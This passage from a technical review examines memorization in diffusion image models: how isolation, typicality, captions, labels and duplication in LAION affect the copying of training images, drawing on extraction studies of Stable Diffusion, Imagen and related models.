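Merger and Goldt explain differences in memorization among unrepeated images by local coverage, which is how much of the data distribution lies close to an image. They start from the exact empirical denoiser, which in effect treats the data as a set of training images, each blurred by noise. Where many blurred images overlap, they merge into a smooth distribution that also covers new images. An image without close neighbours remains a separate peak, so sampling from that peak produces a copy of the image.

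Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability that a random picture from the data distribution lies within a fixed distance of $x$. For $P$ training images drawn independently, the expected number within that distance is $P\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the chance that there are none is

$$(1-p_{\text{in}}(x))^P .$$

If there are 10,000 training images and $p_{\text{in}}$ is 1 in 1,000, $x$ has ten neighbours on average and almost certainly has at least one. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is 1 in 100,000, the average falls to 0.1, and $x$ has a 90% chance of having no neighbours.

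The theory itself concerns images with a very large number $N$ of pixel values. It writes $P=e^{\alpha N}$ and $p_{\text{in}}(x)\approx e^{\nu(x)N}$, so the expected number of neighbours is about $e^{(\alpha+\nu(x))N}$. For large $N$ this is either enormous or practically zero, which gives a sharp rule:

$$\nu(x)<-\alpha:\ \text{memorization at }x,\qquad \nu(x)>-\alpha:\ \text{generalization at }x .$$

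A single model can therefore memorize in one region of the data and generalize in another, even if no image occurs twice.

In trained models, the change is gradual. Merger and Goldt trained diffusion models for a million steps on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, starting at 1,000 images, and generated 4,000 pictures from each model. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Outputs near more isolated images were more likely to count as copies under the distance-ratio test. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in dense regions and lasted longest in sparse ones.

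The same pattern appeared between classes. Pictures of trucks and automobiles vary more than pictures of airplanes and ships, many of which share a blue background, and the models copied trucks and automobiles more. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, people wearing hats make up about 5% of the images and look more varied than the rest, and the model copied their portraits more. When the training set mixed CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits, which look rather alike, the model copied the digits less.

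This measure of isolation makes sense only for distinct images. A picture that occurs eleven times has ten neighbours at distance zero, so it would seem to lie in the densest region and be at no risk of memorization. But identical neighbours give a model nothing to interpolate between. The theory avoids this contradiction by assuming that images are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover deliberate repeats.

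### Images made of common parts

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their models copied typical examples first and unusual ones later, although no example occurred twice. The researchers used synthetic strings of symbols in most experiments so they could calculate exactly how typical each string was.

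The strings come from the Random Hierarchy Model, which starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with a pair, following fixed rules. Here is a small version, adapted from an example in the paper:

- The top symbol $a$ becomes $df$, $dd$ or $fd$, with equal probability.
- The symbol $d$ becomes $hh$, $gi$ or $hg$, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
- The symbol $f$ becomes $ig$, $ii$ or $gh$, with the same three probabilities.

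The string $hhig$ has probability $\tfrac13\times0.6\times0.6=0.12$, while $hggh$ has probability $\tfrac13\times0.1\times0.1\approx0.003$. Even if a training set contained each string exactly once, the pair $hh$ would occur in many other training strings and the pair $hg$ in only a few. The levels are meant to resemble how a picture consists of objects, which consist of parts.

The experiments used four levels, which allow about 6.4 billion possible strings of 16 symbols. The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made the rule probabilities unequal at one level at a time. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings had appeared for the first time. More probable training strings appeared earlier on average, both in networks with 25 million parameters and in networks with 409 million.

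In at least one of the settings, chance cannot explain why probable strings appear early. When only the rules one level below the top have unequal probabilities, generating any string still requires an even choice among six top symbols and 13 even choices among four rules, so no string can have a probability above $1/(6\times4^{13})$, or about one in 400 million. A model that generalized perfectly would produce even the most probable string at most about 0.00025 times, on average, in 100,000 attempts.

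The effect disappeared when the unequal probabilities were at the top level. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that their measurements may have been too coarse to detect it there, or that diffusion models never learn the top symbol as a separate feature. Either way, the finding about common parts doesn't extend to common classes.

### Partial memorization

Models also began to reproduce parts of the training strings before they reproduced whole ones. To detect this, one has to allow for the parts that a model would get right anyway. For a given symbol and rule, let $f$ be the share of all valid parts that occur in the training set. If the model generates $N_g$ valid parts and $N_c$ of them occur in the training set, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define partial memorization as

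$$\lambda=\frac{N_c-f\,N_g}{(1-f)\,N_g}.$$

$\lambda$ is 0 if the model produces training parts no more often than fair sampling would, and 1 if it produces only training parts. Suppose the training set contains 30% of the valid parts. About 300 of every 1,000 valid parts from a fair model would be training parts. If a model produces 440, $\lambda$ is $140/700=0.2$.

In the experiments, $\lambda$ for eight-symbol half-strings rose before copying of whole strings was detectable, and it rose fastest for parts built with common rules. The formula counts any excess of training parts as copying, so it cannot distinguish copying from a general bias towards those parts.

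Around the onset of copying, the models also generated common parts more often than they occurred in the training data, and rare parts less often. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call such output "slop". A model in this phase might produce no copies and still generate images that are less varied than its training set.

They then trained a model on 10,000 CelebA portraits and estimated how typical each portrait was from 38 labelled attributes, such as baldness. At each checkpoint they generated 50,000 pictures and checked them for copies with the distance-ratio test, using the usual cutoff of one third. The model again copied typical portraits earlier than unusual ones, and by the end 29.2% of its outputs were copies. A run on 1,000 portraits reached 98% copies and showed the same overall trend, but with a slight upturn that the synthetic data lacked.

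The generated portraits also had too many common attributes for a time, before most of the copying began. This evidence is less direct because generated portraits have no labels, so a classifier had to supply them. The classifier was right about 90.6% of the time on real portraits.

### Can both findings be right?

The two findings conflict most clearly on CelebA. Merger and Goldt found more copying among portraits with hats, although hats are a rare attribute and one would expect a model to copy those portraits among the last. The papers also seem to disagree about whole groups of images. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models took longer to memorize sets with more rare strings, whereas Merger and Goldt found more copying in varied classes.

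Timing could account for some of the difference. Merger and Goldt examined models at a fixed point, after one million steps, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when each example first appeared. Unusual examples might start late and then catch up. In the synthetic experiments, the copied strings did become less typical on average as training continued. But catching up would only close the gap, so it could not fully explain the results on isolated images, where the gap is reversed.

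A more promising explanation, which neither paper considers, is that the two groups count different things. Merger and Goldt assign each output to its nearest training image and average over the outputs assigned to that image. They appear to calculate each image's copying rate the same way. Suppose a model copies a typical image and an isolated image five times each. If 15 new pictures also lie nearest the typical image, its rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. If only one new picture lies nearest the isolated image, its rate is 5 out of 6, or 83%. The isolated image looks far more at risk, although the model copied both equally often.

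The distance-ratio test could also exaggerate copying of isolated images, which neither group tested. Suppose the nearest neighbour of one training image is at distance 10 and that of another is at distance 5, and the model reproduces both images with an error of 2, at right angles to the direction of the neighbour. The ratios are then about 0.20 and 0.37, so only the reproduction of the isolated image falls below the cutoff of one third. When Merger and Goldt replaced the generated images with unseen ones, they found almost no trend with isolation. This shows that the test doesn't favour isolated images when the pictures are new, but it doesn't rule out a bias when they are imperfect copies.

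This bias can't explain the opposing result from the CelebA experiment by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, which used the same test and still detected typical portraits first. If typical portraits also tend to have close neighbours, the test would have delayed their detection, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

The two papers define "rare" differently. One measures an image's pixel distance from other images, and the other measures how common its parts are. A portrait of a young woman with brown hair could have only common attributes and still differ greatly in its pixels from every other portrait because of its background or the angle of the head. Both papers would predict early or frequent copying of such a picture.

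Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that common parts are easier to memorize because many training examples reinforce them. This fits the earlier argument that an image with more copies takes less time to learn. If the same reasoning applies to parts, removing repeated images still leaves some repetition, because the remaining images share features. A repeated image would be the extreme case, in which all the parts recur together in the same arrangement. Neither paper tests this extension to whole images.

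### Images that a model retains but doesn't generate

A search for copies among generated pictures can also miss images that the network has stored. López Amado and colleagues found such images in an experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a few added from other sources. They measured the critical noise scale, the strongest noise setting at which the network still returns an image fed to it repeatedly. For each source, they flagged an added image if its critical scale exceeded that of 95% of comparable pictures the model had not trained on. This threshold would also flag about 5% of unseen pictures.

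The table covers the added images that never appeared among 100,000 outputs.

| Source of the added images | Share of unsampled images flagged |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with added colour | 88.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.6% |
| Unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 22.0% |

All four shares are well above 5%, and the share is highest for the least typical pictures. Among coloured digits, the test flagged eight of the twelve that occurred only once and all twelve that occurred twice. A network can therefore retain a very unusual image that occurs only once in the training set.

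The CIFAR-10 figure is much weaker evidence about unrepeated images. It corresponds to 10 of 39 unsampled images, or possibly 11 of 43, but only 36 of the added CIFAR-10 images occurred four times or fewer, so at least three of the unsampled images must have occurred eight times. Training on an image raised the median critical scale by only 2% for CIFAR-10 images that occurred once, compared with a threefold increase for coloured digits that occurred once.

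López Amado and colleagues attribute the difference to isolation and repetition affecting separate stages. An isolated image has no close neighbours to compete with, so the network can hold it in place after little training. Whether the model generates the image depends mainly on repetition, so the threshold of about eight occurrences was the same for all four sources.

This offers another way to reconcile the conflicting results on rare images, since a network might easily retain an unusual image and still be slow to generate it. The explanation is incomplete, because Merger and Goldt also searched generated pictures and found copies of isolated images.

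Retention matters in practice if someone already has part of an image. López Amado and colleagues covered one quarter of a picture at a time and had Stable Diffusion fill it in without a caption. The reconstructions tended to be more accurate for images that the model retained without a caption. But those images were already known to be memorized, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with the unsampled digits.

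### How much a count of zero establishes

Jiang and Zou found no copies in the unrepeated classes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, finding none in $M$ independent outputs is still compatible with a true copying rate as high as about $3/M$, since the chance of seeing no copies at that rate is about 5%.

If the unrepeated ImageNet classes contributed 9,500 outputs, their copying rate could still be about 0.03%, or around 300 copies in a million outputs. The result is strong evidence that copying is much rarer in the unrepeated classes than in the repeated ones, but it can't establish that none of the unrepeated images is extractable.

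The count also depends on a cutoff for whole pictures, an SSCD similarity of 0.6. An output that combined parts of several training images could fall below it and not be counted. In the unrepeated CIFAR-10 classes, 5% of the outputs scored above 0.478. Many CIFAR-10 pictures look alike, so interpreting that number requires knowing how similar unseen photographs of the same classes are to the training set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower of their two similarity peaks to new images, and that interpretation needs the same comparison.

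The larger CIFAR-10 model of López Amado and colleagues provides better evidence that unrepeated images escape memorization. A randomly chosen training image that occurred once has a higher critical scale than a randomly chosen unseen image 52.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Some images that seem to be memorized without being repeated may actually be repeats. López Amado and colleagues report that, in the public CIFAR-10 model trained without deliberate repeats, the training images recovered by sampling belong to clusters of near-duplicates. Each image may be listed only once in the training set, but the model was trained on several that are almost the same.

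### Influence without copying

A training image can affect what a model generates even if the model neither copies nor retains it. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained models on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale CelebA portraits and had them generate pictures from the same random noise. Early in training, the models' pictures became more alike. Later they diverged, as Favero and colleagues had also observed.

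The new finding is that the divergence began while the models were still getting better at denoising portraits they had never seen. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this period biased generalization because the model improves by the usual measure while depending more on its particular training images. The average share of copies under the distance-ratio test stayed below 0.1% at every checkpoint.

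Two models could diverge because of random differences in training rather than because of their data, so the researchers also compared the models on noisy versions of both training portraits and unseen portraits. At first the models disagreed equally on both. After the divergence began, how much they disagreed depended on whether one of them had trained on the portrait.

An experiment with synthetic strings made the bias easier to measure, because the ideal denoiser for the true distribution was known. Garnier-Brun and colleagues added noise to a string and had the model remove it. When the model's error on unseen strings was lowest, it recovered training strings more often than unseen ones, relative to the ideal denoiser. They argue that the model first learns general structure that the data support well, then approximates finer structure from individual training examples.

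The biased period was long with 5,000 training strings, shorter with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000. A single unrepeated photograph in a very large collection might therefore have little influence of this kind, although the researchers didn't test large image models.

*Beyond Sample Copying* found a related effect in standard models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At each noise level, it compares the average denoising error on training images, $E_{\text{train}}$, with the average error on unseen validation images, $E_{\text{val}}$:

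$$G=\frac{E_{\text{val}}}{E_{\text{train}}}-1 .$$

If the error is 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on validation images, the gap $G$ is 20%. The gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets, and it was widest at intermediate noise levels. Having seen a particular image hardly helps when the noise is very strong, because the best guess is close to an average of all the images, or when it is very weak, because the picture is already visible.

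The paper calls such a systematic difference between training and unseen images structural memorization, whether or not the model copies anything. It also examined half-finished pictures during generation. Using a separate network to compare image content, it found that the model's predictions were closer to their 20 nearest training images than to their 20 nearest validation images. Longer training widened this gap, although the predictions didn't become less similar to the validation images.

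These measurements average over the whole training set, so they don't show which images have the most influence. A few near-duplicates could contribute more than their share. The measurements also come from models trained without deliberately repeated images, so they don't show whether repeating some images changes how a model treats the rest.

López Amado and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 model, trained with repeated images, to the public model, trained without them. Loss on training images and loss on unseen images differed by about 5% in the model with repeats and by 0.8% in the public model. The model with repeats was trained on each unrepeated image 20% less often, so one might have expected its gap to be smaller. Part of the increase comes from unseen images, on which its loss was 1% to 4.5% higher than the public model's. The rest could come from the repeated images, which fill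 a fifth of the training rows, if the training loss counts every row.

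## How do captions and labels change the effect of repetition?

A caption or label can have much of the same effect as repetition because it narrows down which training images are relevant. If only one training image has a given caption, that image is the only match when someone types the caption, however rare the image is in the full training set. In experiments, varying the captions of repeated images reduced copying, and giving every image a unique label led to heavy copying even without repetition.

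### How a caption narrows the choice

The exact empirical denoiser shows this effect in its simplest form. López Amado and colleagues point out that a caption $c$ enters its formula only through the weight that each training image has at the start:

$$D_\sigma(y;c)=\sum_i \tilde w_i\,x_i,\qquad \tilde w_i\propto w_i(c)\,e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $w_i(c)$, the probability of image $x_i$ given the caption, replaces the repetition count $m_i$ in the earlier formula. A caption that raises one image's weight therefore acts like extra copies of that image, provided the other images keep their relative weights.

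Suppose a training set has 10,000 distinct images. One of them would need 1,111 copies to make up 10% of the rows and 9,999 copies to make up half. A caption that singles out the image can give it the same share without duplicates. If no other image has that caption, the share is 100%, and the exact denoiser returns the image at every noise level. Real captions also change the relative weights of the other images (the word "cat" rules out most pictures of dogs), so a caption's effect can only roughly be converted into a number of copies.

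If no other image shares an image's caption, that image makes up 100% of the training examples with that caption, whether the pair occurs once or a hundred times. Repetition can then matter only by giving the network more training on the same pairing. If every copy has a different caption, that training is spread over many pairings.

Text-to-image models usually strengthen the caption further through classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the finished image once with the caption, $\hat x_c$, and once without it, $\hat x_\varnothing$. The program combines the two as

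$$\hat x_g=\hat x_\varnothing+g\,(\hat x_c-\hat x_\varnothing),$$

with a guidance scale $g$ above 1. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, work out what happens if the network has learned a caption and its image $x^*$ very well. At the first step the input is pure noise, so the prediction without the caption is close to $\mu$, the average of the training images. The prediction with the caption can already be close to $x^*$, which gives

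$$\hat x_g\approx\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu).$$

Suppose one value in the compressed image averages 0.2 over the training set and is 0.5 in $x^*$. With $g=7$, the combined prediction is $0.2+7\times0.3=2.3$, far above the target of 0.5. This prediction shapes the input for the next step, so the caption also influences later predictions made without it. By the last step, both predictions may be close to $x^*$, in which case the model outputs a copy. The analysis assumes an ideal denoiser, so it shows how a caption could retrieve an image but not how often real models learn a caption-image pair well enough for this to happen.

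### Repeating the image, the caption or both

*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* first tested the role of captions in controlled experiments in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned the denoising network of Stable Diffusion v2.1 for 100,000 steps, with 16 images per step. One of their datasets, LAION-10k, has 10,000 captioned web images, so each image appeared about 160 times on average during training. A repetition factor of 5 meant that the training program was five times as likely to pick a repeated image as another one.

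One study compared repeating training images with the same caption and repeating them with varied captions. BLIP, a captioning network, wrote the varied captions, producing 20 for each image. After training, the study generated 4,000 images and took the 95th percentile of their SSCD similarity to the training set.

| Captions | No repetition | Repetition factor 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per image | 0.638 | 0.663 |
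| Varied captions for the repeated images | – | 0.576 |
| Varied captions for every image | 0.420 | 0.470 |

Repeating images with the same captions raised the score slightly, while repeating them with varied captions lowered it below the score without repetition. In *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, the workshop version of this work, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues conclude that repeating images alone either does not contribute to memorization or reduces it.

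That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison between 0.638 and 0.576 changes both the repetition and the captions. Within the top and bottom rows, captions are treated the same way, and repetition raises the score. Varying the captions has a much larger effect, lowering the score by about 0.2 in both columns. The table doesn't report the variation between training runs, so the increase of 0.025 in the top row is weak evidence of an effect. BLIP's descriptions also differ in wording from the original web captions, which could account for some of the 0.2 drop.

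Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) object in *Memory Triggers* that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on part of its original training data may itself increase memorization. The model scored much lower for copying before fine-tuning, so most of the copying must have developed during the experiment. Earlier training on the same images could still have made them easier to memorize.

A further experiment varied the captions without repeating any images. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Imagenette, with one of four kinds of caption:

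- the same words, "An image", for every picture
- the name of the picture's class
- a BLIP description of the picture
- six random tokens (words or parts of words), different for each picture

The identical captions, which come closest to training without captions, led to the least similarity, and the BLIP descriptions led to the most. Random captions identify each image just as uniquely as the descriptions but produced less similarity. A unique caption therefore seems to help the model reproduce an image more closely if it also fits the image's content. The models differed greatly in FID, from 17.7 with BLIP descriptions to 47.4 with class names. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because both copying and a general improvement in the pictures lower FID.

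Evidence from Stable Diffusion v1.4 without any fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. The researchers found about 50 groups of near-identical web images, each with at least 250 members, and generated pictures from 40 captions per group. The model closely reproduced some of these images, but only from groups whose captions were also similar.

Copying also depended on how simple the training image was. In the model trained on LAION-10k without repetition, an output's similarity to its nearest training image had a correlation of −0.32 with the variety of brightness values in that image and −0.29 with its compressed file size. Simpler images therefore had closer matches, although each measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. SSCD sometimes gives high scores to unrelated pictures with plain textures, which may explain part of the relationship.

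### Labels that say nothing about the image

A label can cause copying even if it is unrelated to what the picture shows. Gu and colleagues found that random class labels increased copying on CIFAR-10 about as much as the true labels did. Copying also rose sharply when they divided the same images among a larger number of random labels.

In one experiment, researchers gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images its own label. Within 12,000 passes over the data, more than 65% of the model's outputs were copies, while a model without labels still produced none. Both models were trained on the full training set, with no image deliberately repeated.

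This result shows that copying can occur without repetition. The earlier finding was that copying requires both enough exposures and a large enough share of the data. If a model uses labels or captions, the relevant share may be an image's share of the examples with the same label or caption. Here, each image made up only 0.002% of the training set but 100% of the examples with its label.

A unique label alone is not enough to cause copying. The 12,000 passes presented each image more than nine times as often as in the training of the public CIFAR-10 model discussed earlier. Many images in a web collection have their own captions, yet Stable Diffusion doesn't copy most of them, probably because training presents each pair too few times. Repeating an image can supply the missing exposures, particularly if its caption stays the same. Repetition and a distinctive caption are therefore better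 treated as joint causes of copying in a text-to-image model.

Random labels led to as much memorization as true ones in Gu and colleagues' experiments, but random captions led to less than descriptive captions in the fine-tuning experiments. One likely reason is that Gu and colleagues' model learned a separate internal code for each label, while Stable Diffusion's text encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning. Training the text encoder as well considerably raised the similarity between generated and training images with random captions.

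Adding class names to captions can increase copying, even when there are only ten classes. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's entire denoising network on 400 Imagenette pictures. The copying rate was 22% when every caption was "a picture" and 47% when each caption included the picture's class name. With 2,000 pictures, the rates fell to 0.06% and 0.21%.

### Words that recur with the same picture

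Repeated words can become associated with an image even when the full captions differ. Naseh and colleagues call this word-level duplication. They took about 70,000 images with "Van Gogh" in their captions from LAION-400M, a large web collection, and grouped them by visual similarity. In the largest group, about 2,800 captions contained the words "starry" and "night".

The researchers then generated 500 pictures from each of several prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4. For "Van Gogh starry night", 64.6% of the pictures were similar to the original painting. The share was still 35.6% for "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination", which doesn't mention Van Gogh.

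The effect also seems to depend on how exclusively the caption's words are associated with one artist. About 52% of the images with both "almond" and "blossoming" in their captions belonged to large groups of Van Gogh's works, and prompts with those words produced similar pictures even when they didn't include his name. For "sunflowers", the share was only 2%, and prompts generally had to include his name to produce similar pictures.

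These percentages are based on general visual similarity, not on copying as this report defines it. Naseh and colleagues chose a different similarity cutoff for each group by hand. A picture in the style of a famous painting could pass the cutoff even if it doesn't reproduce any particular photograph of that painting.

They also report that words in a prompt can add objects the prompt didn't request. About 10% of 1,000 training images with "astronaut" in the caption showed a US flag. The flag appeared in 24% to 97.8% of the generated pictures, depending on the prompt, and the highest share came from a prompt for a Russian spacesuit. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on pictures from another generator, Midjourney, to improve its quality, and the flags could partly come from those pictures.

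### Does the model retain the image without its caption?

Even if a caption triggers a copy, the model might also hold the image in place without it. López Amado and colleagues separate the two possibilities with the critical noise scale $\sigma_c$, the strongest noise setting at which the network still returns the image. They measure it under both conditions and define the caption gap as

$$\text{caption gap}=\ln\frac{\sigma_c\ \text{with the caption}}{\sigma_c\ \text{with an empty caption}}.$$

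If the critical scale is 2 with the caption and 0.5 without it, the gap is $\ln4\approx1.39$. A positive gap means the caption helps the model retain the image, and a negative gap means the model retains it better without the caption. A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the model may retain the image in both cases or in neither.

They applied this to Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 70 images the model was known to copy in full, 24 it copied in part and 94 ordinary training images. They also swapped captions among the copied images. The table gives the probability that a copied image with its own caption scores higher than the comparison case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

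| Score | Full copies against ordinary images | Full copies against swapped captions | Partial copies against ordinary images | Partial copies against swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical scale with caption | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.695 | 0.803 |
| Caption gap | 0.857 | 0.908 | 0.824 | 0.939 |
| Size of gap, ignoring its sign | 0.984 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.354 |

The caption gap distinguishes the right caption from a wrong one well, especially for partial copies. With a wrong caption, the gap was often negative, meaning the model retained the image less well than with no caption. A caption evidently helps the model retain a particular image rather than any memorized image.

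For some images, the caption does not explain the retention. Ignoring the sign of the gap improves the separation between full copies and ordinary images from 0.857 to 0.984. This is possible only if at least nine of the 70 fully copied images have a negative gap with their own captions. The model apparently retains those images better without the caption, even though prompting with the caption reliably generates them.

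Averaging over the whole picture obscures the effect for partial copies. When López Amado and colleagues measured the gap separately at each location and averaged its size, the score against ordinary images rose from 0.879 to 0.993. In their examples, the gap was large where every output repeated the training image, as with the furniture in a room, and near zero where the outputs varied, as with the pattern on a curtain.

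Results from altered prompts also indicate how much copying depends on exact wording. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested 61 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 was reported to copy. They compared each image's similarity scores with those of control images and set the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. With the original prompts, the test detected copying in 36 images. After random changes to the prompts, it no longer detected copying in two thirds of those images. The main test looks for typical copying, so the model might still occasionally copy some of the undetected images.

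### What part of the caption acts as the key?

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the signal that retrieves a memorized image seems to come mainly from a summary of the caption. The text encoder, CLIP, turns each prompt into 77 lists of numbers. Some correspond to the words, one to a marker for the end of the text, and the rest to padding that repeats the end marker. CLIP's training makes the end marker represent the whole caption, so the padding effectively repeats that summary.

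Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, removed three parts of the CLIP text embedding in turn for 458 prompts known to trigger copying. The SSCD similarity between the new and original outputs was 0.42 without the word entries, 0.95 without the end marker and 0.07 without the padding. The words still matter, because CLIP builds the summary from them, but the denoising network appears to receive their information mostly through the padding.

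Removing all the padding often damages the picture, which would also lower its similarity to the original. Replacing the padding with exclamation marks does less damage. When Kim and No did this, similarity fell to 0.14, but the pictures still matched their prompts.

Kim and No also argue that different padding, rather than deduplication, is the main reason Stable Diffusion v2.1 makes far fewer exact copies than v1.4. Their evidence can't establish this, because the two versions also differ in text encoder and training data. Isolating the effect of padding would require training models that differ only in padding.

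CLIP's padding can't be the only cause of copying, because partial copying also occurs in DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder, T5 (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*). Their experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that a caption can strongly influence an image without producing a copy. They spread the network's attention over neighbouring positions in the caption during the early steps and reduced the weight of the padding to a tenth. Doubling the weight of the words then made the pictures fit their prompts better, while their similarity to the training images stayed about the same.

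Total attention to the words can increase even as the word that originally held the most attention loses some. For example, if all the attention is on one word, the narrowest setting leaves about 40% of it there and spreads the rest across other words. Doubling the result gives the original word about 80% of the attention it started with, although the total across all the words has doubled.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4. In May 2026, Kim and No wrote that researchers had not yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization.

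## How repeated are images on the web, and what have models trained on them reproduced?

About a third of the images in LAION-2B, the set of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, are duplicates. Researchers have recovered more than a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion almost unchanged, most of which appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Newer models seem to copy whole images less often, but they can still reproduce photographs that online shops reuse for many products.

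### Duplication in LAION

LAION-2B contains about two billion images with English captions, gathered automatically from web pages. The same picture often appears on many pages because news sites publish the same agency photographs, fans repost film posters, and companies reuse their logos.

Online shops add a less obvious kind of repetition. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) describes print-on-demand shops, which print designs on goods such as T-shirts and shower curtains. The shops' software places each design on a ready-made photograph of the product, so one photograph can produce many pictures that differ only in the printed area.

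In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) compared compressed CLIP encodings of the images in LAION-2B and found roughly 700 million duplicates. Of 100,000 checked against the full encodings, about 91% still counted as duplicates. Both steps rely on CLIP and could share its errors, but a simpler test supports the scale of the estimate, since around 500 million of the duplicates are identical files, according to Webster (2023) in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*.

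Somepalli and colleagues report a figure that seems much higher. They drew 1,000 random images from a subset of 12 million that LAION had selected for visual quality, and found that these images occurred 11.6 times on average. (They counted two images as duplicates if their SSCD similarity was above 0.95.)

The two results are compatible because a random row is more likely to belong to a heavily repeated image. If there are $n$ distinct images and image $i$ occurs $m_i$ times, the two averages are

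$$\text{per distinct image}=\frac{\sum_i m_i}{n},\qquad \text{for a random row}=\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Suppose a collection has 1,000 distinct images, of which 980 occur once and 20 occur 26 times each. The collection has 1,500 rows, and a third of them are surplus copies of those 20 images. A distinct image occurs 1.5 times on average, but the image in a randomly chosen row occurs 9.7 times on average.

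Repetition in LAION is probably uneven. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* reports roughly 50 groups of near-identical images from a slice of eight million. The groups had about 45,000 members in total, an average of about 900 each. The slice may not be typical, because LAION lists images from similar web addresses together, which makes large groups easier to find.

### The first large extraction study

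Nasr and colleagues ran the first large search for copied images in a model trained on web data, Stable Diffusion. They put its training set at 160 million images and used CLIP encodings to find the 350,000 most duplicated. They then generated 500 pictures from each of those images' captions, 175 million in all. A model that keeps producing nearly the same picture from different random noise is probably reproducing a training image, so they looked for captions that gave such repetitive output and compared the results with the training data.

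They confirmed 94 copies using a strict limit on pixel distance, and 109 when they also judged the images by eye. The 109 copies amount to about one for every 3,200 captions they tried. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but 100 occurrences among 160 million images is still less than one in a million.

However, one hundred repeats is not a safe limit. Nasr and colleagues point out that they searched only heavily duplicated images, so they would have missed most copies of less repeated ones.

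Heavy duplication doesn't guarantee that a model will copy an image. Webster and colleagues took 100 of the most duplicated images in LAION-2B and generated nine pictures from each image's caption. They found several copies that earlier searches had not reported, including a photograph of Sylvester Stallone that the model produced whatever the starting noise. But the model did not copy other highly duplicated images. This may be partly because some images appeared with the same caption more often than others.

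Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 890 million. They identified copies of 23 images out of 1,000 and concluded that Imagen memorizes far more than Stable Diffusion. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1,000 images were the most duplicated in Imagen's training set, while the Stable Diffusion search extended to 350,000 images, most of which presumably had fewer duplicates.

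Their experiment with unusual images is more informative. They ranked training images by how far their CLIP encodings lay from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the most isolated ones. Imagen reproduced three of the top 500, each of which occurred only once in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the top 10,000. A model trained on web data can therefore copy an unrepeated image. The three copies fit Merger and Goldt's finding that isolated images are more at risk, although the experiment included no typical unrepeated images for comparison.

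### Copies of a shared template

Many generated copies match a training image except in one region. Webster calls these template copies. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduces a furnished room from a flooring shop, but the carpet's colour varies. Each version in the training data shows a different carpet, so the complete picture has few near-duplicates there, although the rest of the room recurs in a great many images.

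Webster searched for copies among the two million most duplicated image-caption pairs in LAION-2B, then tried the captions that had produced copies on other models. The table gives the number of copies found. The column headed "Exact copy of another image" counts cases where the model reproduced a training image other than the one paired with the caption.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copy of the caption's image | Exact copy of another image | Template copy |
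|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Exact copies almost disappear in the two models whose developers removed duplicates, while template copies fall by only about half or two-thirds. One would expect this if deduplication compares whole pictures. Realistic Vision, which other developers fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1, still copies the same images.

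The table can't show how much of the difference is due to deduplication. The captions came from a search on Stable Diffusion 1, so the counts leave out images that only the other models memorized. The models also differ in ways that include their text encoders. Webster tested Midjourney by hand, with only about 100 prompts.

Much of the later research on Stable Diffusion relies on the 500 captions that Webster published. Kim and No note that only 345 of them are labeled with a confirmed type of copying, and only 86 reliably reproduce the training image paired with the caption. Others work only with particular starting noise or produce badly degraded images. Findings about memorization in Stable Diffusion may therefore reflect a small and unusual set of images.

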